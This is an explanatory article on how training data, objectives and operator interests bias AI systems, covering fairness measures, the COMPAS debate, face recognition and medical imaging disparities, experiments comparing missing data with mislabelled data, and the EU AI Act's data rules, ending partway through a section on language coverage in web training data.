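# How training data, engagement targets and platform interests bias AI systems

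## What counts as bias, and where it can enter an AI system

Bias in an AI system is a systematic skew in its outputs. The skew can be an unjustified disparity between groups of people, as when a hiring tool passes over capable women more often than equally capable men. It can also be a distortion, meaning a gap between what an output is and what the operator presents it as. For example, an online shop distorts its search results if it promises the best matches but puts its own brand first regardless of fit. Either kind of skew can come from the data the system learned from, from its objective (the quantity its builders set it to maximise or minimise), or from the commercial or political interests of whoever runs it.

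The worry is older than machine learning. Abeba Birhane, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built one of Bank of America's first computer systems in the early 1950s and described how such machines let large institutions entrench their existing hierarchies. More recent cases come from government offices as well as companies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud that disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities, leading to false accusations and financial devastation. Austria's public employment service rated job seekers' prospects systematically lower if they were women, older or disabled, which reduced their access to support programmes.

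### From data to decision

Most of these systems learn from examples. A firm that wants software to screen job applicants, for instance, might start with records of past employees. Each record holds features, such as degrees and previous jobs, and a label, which is the recorded answer the software should learn to predict, such as whether a manager rated the person highly. Suresh and Guttag (2019) note in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that collecting data involves choosing a population and deciding what to measure about it. Many practitioners use an existing dataset instead, and so inherit the choices of the people who collected it.

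Next comes the objective. A computer cannot count "good employees", so somebody has to name a measurable stand-in, such as first-year sales, time in the post or the manager's rating. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, pointed out that reasonable people will disagree about the stand-in, and that each version can weigh more or less heavily on groups the law protects. The builders also pick a loss function *J*, which puts a number on how wrong each prediction is. Training then searches for the function *f*, the model, with the lowest average loss over the examples:

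$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,J(f(x),\, y)\,]$$

Here *x* stands for a person's features and *y* for the label. A model has low loss when its predictions match the record, so the fitted model partly reproduces the record's regularities, fair or unfair. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, make this point about practically every learning algorithm.

The model outputs a score. To turn scores into decisions, the firm sets a threshold τ, invites everyone whose score exceeds it and rejects the rest. A feed or search engine instead sorts many items by score and shows the first few, so a small difference in score can determine whether anybody sees an item. At this stage the operator can also add rules that the model never learned, such as a paid slot, a block on some topic or a bonus for in-house products.

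Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same steps with text. During the main training, the label is the next word of a passage. Their makers then tune them further, often using people's judgements of their answers.

Bias can also enter through the way people respond to a system's output. A recruiter may follow a score or overrule it, and a prejudiced recruiter can use a fair score unfairly. The people affected by the system's decisions also adapt. Fazelpour and Danks observe that if a university offers extra help only to students below a certain grade average, some students have a reason to let their grades slip. Much of this behaviour ends up in the next round of training data.

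### Three meanings of the word

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that some writers use "bias" as a neutral description and others as an accusation, which hampers discussions of what to do about it. Fazelpour and Danks suggest treating bias as systematic deviation from a norm and saying which norm. For statisticians, the norm is the true value, and a predictor is biased if its errors lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. For lawyers and civil rights groups, the norm is equal treatment, and bias is an unjustified disparity between groups. People who study feeds or search results more often have a third norm in mind, that users should see what the operator says it is showing them.

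A system can fail one of these norms and meet the others. A model that overrates every applicant by ten points has a large statistical bias, but if the firm interviews the fifty highest scorers, it still picks the same fifty people. The shop that favours its own brand may treat customers alike regardless of sex or age, and its model may forecast purchases very well, but the shop still doesn't give customers the best match they asked for.

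Disparity without either of the other faults is the hardest case. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software estimated which employees would soon quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. An employer could have used it to rank people honestly by expected turnover, with no statistical error. But because American neighbourhoods are segregated by race and ethnicity, the feature would have lowered some groups' scores more than others'. Evolv left it out, though other companies used it. Distance from work is a proxy here in one common sense, a feature that reveals a protected characteristic (a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment). Barocas and Selbst admit that there is no obvious way to say how closely a feature must track such a trait before it becomes worrisome, or how useful it must be to justify including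 it anyway.

Norms can also conflict. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would match the actual proportion but also help to reinforce a stereotype. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Suresh and Guttag treat the choice as a judgement that should involve the people affected, since even perfect data could not settle it.

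### Measuring a disparity between groups

Two measures come up again and again. Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate. Write Ŷ = 1 for a positive decision and *G* for a person's group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

The formula leaves out who deserved a positive decision. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) describes this as convenient, because true merit is often hard to define or observe, and records of it may reflect the prejudices of whoever kept them. Leaving merit out also means the rule can favour members of a group that does worse on the observed criteria.

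The other measure does use the true outcome, *Y*. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016): among the people who really are qualified (*Y* = 1), each group should have the same chance of a positive decision. The equal-opportunity gap is the distance from that ideal:

$$\left|\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b)\,\right|$$

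The invented figures below show two hiring tools, each applied to 100 applicants from group *a* and 100 from group *b*.

| Tool | Group | Qualified | Invited | Qualified and invited | Invitation rate | Share of the qualified invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | 60 | 40 | 36 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | *b* | 30 | 40 | 27 | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | *a* | 60 | 52 | 48 | 52% | 80% |
| 2 | *b* | 30 | 31 | 24 | 31% | 80% |

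Tool 1 satisfies demographic parity exactly but has an equal-opportunity gap of 30 percentage points. Tool 2 has no equal-opportunity gap, but its invitation rates differ by 21 percentage points between the groups. Calling either tool biased requires explaining why group *b* has fewer qualified applicants and whether the record of who is qualified can be trusted.

Tool 2 also wrongly invites 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group (4 of 40 and 7 of 70), so its error rates are identical across groups. Yet 92% of invited applicants from group *a* are qualified, compared with 77% from group *b*, so an invitation is weaker evidence of merit for applicants from group *b*.

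Much of the modern debate began with a conflict between two standards of fairness in COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so the tool was even-handed by another standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, computer scientists then proved that a tool cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect.

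Philosophers disagree about how statistical measures bear on fairness. Brian Hedden holds that, of the proposed measures, fairness requires only that a given score correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its builders could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably burdening everyone else. Green and Hu deny that incompatible statistical measures make fairness impossible. A measured gap is therefore good evidence of a disparity, but showing that the disparity is unjustified takes a separate argument.

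### Where existing classifications put the three sources

Researchers have classified the origins of bias in several ways. Their schemes clearly include data, split objectives across categories, and usually have no separate category for the operator's interests.

Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) divide bias into three kinds. In Birhane's summary, pre-existing bias comes from society's institutions and habits, technical bias from the limits of the technology, and emergent bias from the way people use a finished system. Bias from records of an unequal society is pre-existing. Bias from an objective may be technical, if the builders settled for what they could measure, or emergent, if a sensible objective is applied to a use it does not fit. Bias from a company's business model could be called pre-existing, if the model counts as a social institution, but that would put it in the same category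 as prejudices that nobody at the company chose.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst concentrate on unintentional discrimination. Their testimony from the previous year describes how it can arise. The objective can introduce bias when the employer's definition of a good worker disadvantages a group, and the data can do so when the examples are prejudiced or unrepresentative. Features can also be too coarse. A degree from a famous university reveals little about skill but is easy to check, and employers who rely on it misjudge groups that hold such degrees less often. Even accurate features can act as proxies for group membership, as distance from work did for Evolv.

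Barocas and Selbst discuss deliberate bias as "masking", where an employer hides conscious prejudice behind an innocent-looking feature. They thought it the lesser problem because most employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from an expensive way of hiding it. Their argument is persuasive about prejudice, but it is weaker when an operator has no ill will toward any group and simply earns money from the bias.

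Suresh and Guttag follow the stages of development, and their 2019 scheme has six headings:

- historical bias, which exists in the world before anyone measures it;
- representation bias, where the training population covers some people too thinly;
- measurement bias, where features or labels are poor stand-ins for the thing that matters;
- aggregation bias, where one model serves populations that need different ones;
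- evaluation bias, where the test population or the performance metric is unsuitable;
- deployment bias, where people use or interpret the finished system inappropriately.

The original framework covers objectives under measurement bias and evaluation bias. A 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, added a seventh category, learning bias, which covers modelling choices such as the objective function. Neither version has a category for what the operator stands to gain.

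Fazelpour and Danks divide the process of building and deploying a system into problem specification, data, modelling and validation, and deployment. They give objectives a large part in problem specification and in modelling and validation. In their running example, a university predicts "student success", which it might do to help students, save the cost of dropouts, improve its reputation or attract government money. Each aim changes what the university measures and who benefits. Still, they treat these aims as part of problem specification and do not list them as a separate source of bias. Bagattini and Shao (2025), in *Prejudiced Futures?*, restate the scheme and add that a few highly influential institutions often have the authority to define the targets. Silva and Kenney (2018) focus on digital platforms, but their five-phase model also maps where bias may occur.

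Classifying bias by stage shows where it enters a system. An owner's interest doesn't belong to any one stage, because the owner can act on it by buying one dataset instead of another, choosing the objective or adding a rule after the model has run. Birhane reports a harsher criticism, that the term "algorithmic bias" makes harms look like accidents and so removes responsibility for them. Even if most harms are not deliberate, better data will fix a skew only when someone collects it, and an owner who profits from the skew has little reason to do so.

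### Telling the sources apart

We can test which source is causing a skew by changing one, holding the other two fixed, and seeing whether the skew changes. Suresh and Guttag give a hypothetical example of changing the data. An engineer notices that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women until the dataset has as many women as men, and performance on women improves. Her co-worker has a hiring model that seldom rates women as suitable, so he also collects more data on women, but the model's behavior doesn't change. His labels are human ratings, which are an imperfect substitute for actual qualification, and more ratings from the same source have the same flaw.

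So "changing the data" has to include changing the labels. If raters gave women lower marks for equal work, the fault still lies in the data because the recorded marks are wrong. Honest ratings can also measure the wrong thing, in which case the fault lies in the objective. We can test for this by keeping the same records and training on a different target. Fazelpour and Danks give an example in which minority students face extra difficulties in their first year at university. A model that defines success as first-year grades may hurt these students' chances of admission or financial aid more than one that uses second-year grades, even with the same students in the records.

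Researchers can test for bias from a platform's interests by keeping the data and model fixed and varying the operator's stake in the result. For example, two listings in an online shop might have the same relevance score, but one is for the shop's own product and the other is for a rival's. If the shop's product still appears higher, a rule outside the model put it there.

A bias does not always have a single source. Scarce data on a minority may do little harm until an objective rewards average accuracy, and then changing either the data or the objective shrinks the gap. The owner's interest may also have influenced the choice of objective. If so, the test shows no effect of that interest when the objective is held fixed, and only evidence about why the owner chose the objective can reveal it. Outsiders can seldom retrain a company's model, so they rely on audits, which usually vary one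 input, such as the name on a CV or the seller of a product, and compare the outputs. Such an audit can establish that a skew exists, but tracing it to a source often takes internal documents or a change that the company makes itself.

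## Unrepresentative and mislabelled training data

Training data can put a group at a disadvantage by including too few of its members or by mislabelling their data. Early research and most public debate focused on underrepresentation. Later experiments suggest that mislabelling is often more serious, although this depends on the model and on how one measures the harm.

A dataset is imbalanced if groups appear in it in unequal numbers. A group is under-represented if its share of the data is smaller than its share of the people the system serves. If one in ten of a hospital's patients is Black, and one in ten of its training images is of a Black patient, the images are imbalanced but Black patients are not under-represented. A model trained on these images can still do worse for Black patients, because training reduces the total error across all the images, and few of them are of Black patients.

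### Why average error favours the larger group

Standard training minimises average error. Suppose group *g* makes up a share *w* of the examples, and a model *f* gets a fraction *E* of that group's cases wrong. The total is the sum of each group's error weighted by its share:

$$E(f) = \sum_g w_g\,E_g(f)$$

If group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%, cutting A's error rate by one percentage point lowers the overall error rate as much as cutting B's by nine. When a model cannot fit both groups well, fitting A gives the lower overall error rate.

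Imagine a screening test with a single reading *x*, which takes every value between −2 and 2 equally often in both groups. Members of A have the disease when *x* exceeds 0, and members of B when it exceeds 1. The model has no information about who belongs to which group, so it needs one cut-off *t* and calls everyone above it ill. A cut-off below 0 or above 1 only adds mistakes in both groups. Between 0 and 1, the model misses the ill members of A whose readings lie between 0 and *t*, and wrongly diagnoses the healthy members of B whose readings lie between *t* and 1. The readings span a range of 4, so the errors are:

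$$E_A = \frac{t}{4}, \qquad E_B = \frac{1-t}{4}$$

$$E = 0.9\cdot\frac{t}{4} + 0.1\cdot\frac{1-t}{4} = 0.025 + 0.2\,t$$

Any increase in *t* raises the total, so the best cut-off is 0. Group A then has no errors and group B has an error rate of 25%. The overall rate is only 2.5%, so a developer who checked nothing else would think the model was excellent. The equal-opportunity gap doesn't reveal the problem either, because the model detects every ill person in both groups. All of B's errors are false alarms, which affect a third of its healthy members.

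Balancing the data doesn't settle the matter. With equal numbers from each group, the total is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{4} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{4} = \frac{1}{8}$$

for every *t* between 0 and 1. A cut-off of 0 puts all the errors on B, a cut-off of 1 puts them all on A, and 0.5 splits them evenly, yet all of these tie at 12.5%. If A's share rises to just 51%, the best cut-off is 0 again.

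A model that can tell the groups apart can avoid the conflict by using a cut-off of 0 for A and 1 for B, and it then makes no errors, even with the original 90/10 mix. A proxy for group membership can take the place of a column that records the group. Imbalance would also do little harm if both groups followed the same rule. If the disease began at 0 in B as well, the model could learn B's cut-off from A's records alone, as long as those records covered the readings that occur in B.

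### Noisier estimates from few examples

Scarce data also causes harm unrelated to conflicting rules. A model estimates its cut-offs from a sample, and an estimate from thirty people depends more on chance than one from thirty thousand. More data reduces this kind of error, but in the screening example, another million records at 90/10 would leave the cut-off at 0.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separated the two effects by splitting each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance:

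$$\bar\gamma_a = \bar N_a + \bar B_a + \bar V_a$$

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make using the available features. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error from using a type of model that cannot fit the group's true pattern, as with the single cut-off. Variance is the error from training on one particular sample. The remedy for a difference in variance is more examples, the remedy for a difference in bias is a more flexible model, and the remedy for a difference in noise is better features.

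Chen and colleagues ran their main test on Adult, a set of 32,561 records from the 1994 US census used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. When they enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the equal-opportunity gap (the difference between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model missed) fell by 40%. But their fitted curve levelled off at a gap of about 0.04, so unlimited data of the same kind would not have closed it. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspected that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men, in which case finer job categories would help more than extra records.

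A group's size in the data is a poor guide to the model's error rate for that group. In a second test, on clinical notes from 25,879 intensive-care patients, the model predicted deaths most accurately for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, while White patients made up 71%.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled how much a group gains from its own data and how much from everyone else's:

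$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

*R* is the group's error, *n* with the subscript *g* is the number of examples from that group, and plain *n* is the size of the whole dataset. The first term shrinks only with examples from the group itself, the second shrinks with examples from any group, and δ is error that more data cannot remove. If σ is the same for all groups, the mix that minimises total error gives small groups more than their share of the population, because an extra example from a small group reduces error more than one from a large group. For a population split 90/10 and *p* = 1, the best training mix is 75/25. So when the problem is noise from small samples, oversampling a minority can improve the overall average as well as the minority's results.

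The formula fitted the broad trends in five datasets, but some groups benefited much more than others from data on other groups. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, images of patients aged 55 and over improved the model's performance on younger patients, but images of younger patients did little to improve its performance on the older group. Overall error stayed fairly flat across a wide range of group proportions, although errors within each group varied much more. In the skin images, overall error rose sharply only when the older group made up less than about 20% of the training set.

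### Face recognition since Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) drew public attention to the people missing from training data. They tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies responded by collecting more pictures of the groups their products had misjudged. Rolf and colleagues note that this often raised overall accuracy as well.

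Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. Face recognition software compares two photographs, scores their similarity and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. In 2019 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that most such algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. NIST also urged caution about drawing conclusions from Buolamwini's work and similar studies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics*.

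NIST's *FRTE Demographics* distinguishes two errors with different causes. Failures to match two pictures of the same person depend heavily on photography, such as too little light for dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very tall traveller. False matches between different people occur even with perfect pictures if an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. Under-representation in the training images can cause this difference. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that group differences remained in NIST's September 2026 results.

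British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software, made by Cognitec. If the right person was in the database, the search returned that person more than 99% of the time at the setting police used, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). At a lower setting, searches returned false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, as reported in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, according to *Urgent clarity sought over racial bias in UK police facial recognition technology*. For the setting police used, the Home Office conceded only that the software was more likely to return wrong people from some groups "in a limited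 set of circumstances".

Some of this disparity depends on the threshold the operator chooses. A scientist from the same laboratory told MPs that a different system, used by London's police, showed bias against Black people only at low thresholds (Biometric Update, *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*). Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* found that forces had successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias in the national database, after complaining that the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

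The Home Office has since bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The laboratory found no difference in that algorithm's performance between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. Large disparities are therefore avoidable in this task, but outsiders can't tell whether better data made the difference without seeing both companies' training images. Cognitec says its newer versions greatly reduce bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

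In November 2026, UK police inspectors reported that the algorithm for searching stored photographs was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. They also reported that some investigators didn't know the algorithm's results were leads, not evidence. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches as of March 2026.

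### Medical images

Early results in medicine also suggested that bias came from underrepresentation. In 2020, Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained classifiers on chest X-rays with different proportions of men and women, and found that performance dropped for whichever sex had fewer images. Later studies were less consistent. In some, performance for women stayed the same or got worse as the share of women's images rose.

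*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) offers an explanation similar to the shared rule in the screening example. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer uses that list to make the decision. If men and women with the same diagnosis have similar representations, the network can apply to women what it learned from men, but if their representations are very different, it needs examples of both.

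They proved a version of this for a network in which only the last layer changes. Take two training sets that differ only in their mix of groups, and let ε bound the distance between the groups' representations among people with the same diagnosis (0 means identical, 1 means no overlap). Switching from one training set to the other can then change a group's accuracy by at most:

$$|\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{group}}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{overall}}|$$

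Researchers tested how a group's share of the data in one stage of training affects accuracy, varying it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while keeping the size of the training set fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not that stage included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if it had trained on none of them. Results also depended on how the data was grouped in two large radiology models, each built from more than a million images. Balancing their later training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by type of procedure or camera view raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

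A group may get worse care even when changing the mix of training data does not help it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, trained one network on the NIH collection of chest X-rays and another on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs. On average across the chest conditions, the X-ray network found 46% of men's cases and 44% of women's. The skin network found 70% of tumours on lighter skin and 61% on very dark skin. Removing every dark-skinned patient from the training set lowered the figure for very dark skin only to 58%.

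### Missing people compared with wrong labels

That run was part of a larger experiment in which Ceccon and colleagues compared the two faults in seven public datasets. Besides the two image collections and Adult, they used Compas (reoffending), Crime (violence in US communities), Folktables (employment) and German (credit risk). For each dataset, they identified a historically disadvantaged group and a positive outcome, such as a high income or good credit. In the image datasets, the positive outcome was a disease finding, since a diagnosis leads to treatment.

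They then damaged the training data in two ways. In some runs they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative, as if a prejudiced clerk had recorded high-earning women as low earners. This is label bias, where the recorded answers are systematically wrong for one group. They trained each version ten times and measured the equal-opportunity gap on unaltered test data. The test data had to be unaltered because a model that has learned labelling errors looks accurate when the test labels contain the same errors.

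The table shows the average gaps for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, and for neural networks on the two image collections. The last column measures how well the other features act as proxies for group membership. It gives the chance that a classifier using only those features can tell which of two random people from different groups belongs to which group. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

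| Dataset and trait | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
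| German, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

In the Adult dataset, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels widened the gap between the sexes from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as removing all the women did. Removing 80% of the women widened it only to 0.09. In other cases, removing a whole group changed the gap little, and for unmarried people in Adult it narrowed the gap. A model trained without a group applies the rule it learned from everyone else, which often works tolerably well, whereas a model trained on wrong labels learns a wrong rule.

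If a model can identify a group through proxies, mislabelled training data can make it wrongly reject members of that group. Suppose that people with certain features have a true chance *p* of a positive outcome, and that someone changes a fraction *f* of one group's positive labels to negative. In the records, the chance for group members with those features falls to (1 − *f*)*p*. A model that learns this pattern and accepts anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50% will wrongly reject some of them. If *f* is 20%, it wrongly rejects those whose true chance is at least 50% but below 62.5%. If *f* is more than half, it rejects everyone in the group, whatever their true chance.

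Without proxies, the model can learn only a blend of both groups' records. If the affected group makes up a share *b* of the people with those features, the apparent chance is (1 − *bf*)*p* for everyone. With *b* at 10% and *f* at 20%, the bar rises from 50% to about 51% for both groups.

The measured results follow this pattern. In the Adult dataset, which has strong proxies for sex, flipping 80% of women's positive labels cut the share of high-earning women that logistic regression identified from 53% to 7%, while the share for men stayed at about 60%. The Compas dataset has weaker proxies for race, and the harm extended to both groups. Flipping all of the Black defendants' positive labels cut the share of non-reoffenders that the model recognised from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. The gap between the groups barely changed, from 17 percentage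 points to 15, even though the model now missed most non-reoffenders in both.

When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time, the same label flips widened the gap less. Removing proxies may therefore help when the labels are biased, but it can do harm when the labels are sound and groups need different rules. In the screening example, a feature that revealed the group eliminated every error.

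### How far the comparison generalises

Removing women from Adult and flipping a fifth of their labels produced exactly the same gap only for logistic regression. Ceccon and colleagues also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and support vector classifiers, which look for the widest boundary between two classes. Removing women produced a gap of 0.30 for the forests and 0.25 for the support vector classifiers, while flipping 20% of their labels produced gaps of 0.20 and 0.18. With a fifth of the women still present, the gaps were 0.12 and 0.10, so keeping even a small part of a group in the data can prevent most of the damage. This is consistent with Rolf and colleagues' finding that overall error rises sharply only when a group nearly disappears.

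The choice of measure also favours the conclusion that labels matter more. Flipping positive labels to negative trains a model to miss positives, and the equal-opportunity gap counts only missed positives. In the screening example, the gap was zero even though a quarter of group B received wrong results. Ceccon and colleagues also report differences in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to mistakes on positives and negatives. By that measure, removing the group did slightly more damage than flipping 20% of its labels in both image collections, and clearly more for the random forests on the Adult dataset when groups were defined by sex.

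The experiment also did not test what happens when a developer adds people from a group, because every run started from the group's original share and reduced it. Non-white people made up only 11% of Folktables and dark-skinned patients 14% of Fitzpatrick17k, so the models may already have been following the majority before anyone was removed. The test labels were clean only in the sense that nobody had altered them further. The NIH labels, for instance, came from software that read radiologists' reports, so if doctors had missed some diagnoses more often in women, the labels would contain the same errors.

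Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when label bias is weak, leaving a group out of the training data can be better for that group, but their evidence is thin. After a 20% label flip, omission narrowed the gap for unmarried people in the Adult dataset by 0.13 ± 0.06. In the other datasets, the change was within the margin of uncertainty or the gap widened slightly.

Balancing by sex or race also did little in Alloula and colleagues' radiology models, so part of the result extends to larger systems. The skin pictures from a missing source suggest that it may not extend to every group. Face recognition may be another exception, because software that has learned which details distinguish white men from one another has not necessarily learned which details distinguish Black women. Languages also differ far more from one another than men's chest X-rays do from women's. I expect wrong labels to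 hurt any group that a model can identify, while the harm from leaving people out of the data depends on how much their group differs from those who remain.

### Remedies

When the data under-represent a group, developers can reweight its examples. If the group makes up 10% of the population but 1% of the data, each of its examples gets a weight of 10. This corrects the average, but counting 100 people as 1,000 does not reduce the sampling noise. In Rolf and colleagues' tests, reweighting had little effect on random forests and made a model of book ratings worse. It helped most in image tasks where one group was almost absent from the data.

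Worst-group training minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst, instead of the average error. In the screening example, it would choose a cut-off of 0.5 and give both groups an error rate of 12.5%. Overall error would rise from 2.5% to 12.5%, and the model would now miss a quarter of the ill members of A. The trade-off can be smaller in practice. On Rolf and colleagues' two image tasks, worst-group training reduced the groups' errors more than reweighting did, and for some unbalanced mixes of data it lowered overall error too. Neither method did as well as starting with a better mix of data.

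Both methods also depend on accurate labels. If a clerk has recorded a fifth of women's successes as failures, giving women's records more weight also amplifies those errors. Chen and colleagues proved that when a group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available features, no model can close the gap unless it gets extra information or is deliberately made less accurate for some people.

Collecting more data from under-represented groups addresses scarcity directly, and the companies criticised in *Gender Shades* had some success with it. Rolf and colleagues tried to work out in advance how much data to collect from each group. They took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, fitted their error formula to it, and used the result to choose the mix for a larger sample. On average, this gave a lower error for the worst-performing group than using equal numbers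 or population shares, without raising overall error. But the recommended mix depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. For a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. Collecting more data about a minority can also mean more surveillance of it, or weaker consent.

Alloula and colleagues suggest measuring how far apart the groups' representations are before spending the money. Ceccon and colleagues would prioritise testing over training when using scarce, carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups, because a developer with too few test records cannot reliably measure a gap between groups.

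The direct remedy for label bias is to correct the labels. Ceccon and colleagues' runs on the original data show that undoing all their label flips in Adult would return the gap by sex from 0.21 to 0.08. Outside an experiment, nobody has the original labels to restore, but a hospital could ask several specialists to reread its X-rays, and an employer could compare managers' ratings with another record of performance. Sometimes it is better to predict something else, such as health need instead of health spending.

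Wrong labels are hard to find. Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no clean test set, based on how well a model separates positives from negatives in each group. It rose with the number of flipped labels in most of their datasets but barely changed in Compas. They concede that numbers alone may not be enough to distinguish corrupted data from a real difference between groups.

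### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act addresses both faults in the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and policing. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

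Sufficient representation depends on the people the system will serve, so the article does not require equal numbers from every group. Its wording on errors also covers mislabelled records. But the article sets no numerical limits, and Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law leaves developers to guess how to show that they have done enough.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July. They will now apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*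 confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 10.

Developers can't compare error rates by race without knowing people's race, but EU law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The amendment's new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems process this data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, according to Cuatrecasas. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes a narrower permission for organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI. They may process sensitive data only to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

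The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Danish Standards says work on the European standards is continuing.

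## Uneven coverage of languages and cultures in language models

Language models learn mainly from web text, and the web covers some languages and communities far better than others. Because training minimises average error, it favours the languages with the most text. Developers also decide which pages to keep, how to split text into tokens and whose judgements to use in later training, and each choice changes whom the models serve well.

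### From the web to the training set

Most developers use at least part of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a non-profit foundation, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Common Crawl's October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' language skills, gives these language shares for the March 2026 crawl. The speaker numbers include second-language speakers.

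| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 5.0% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.1% |
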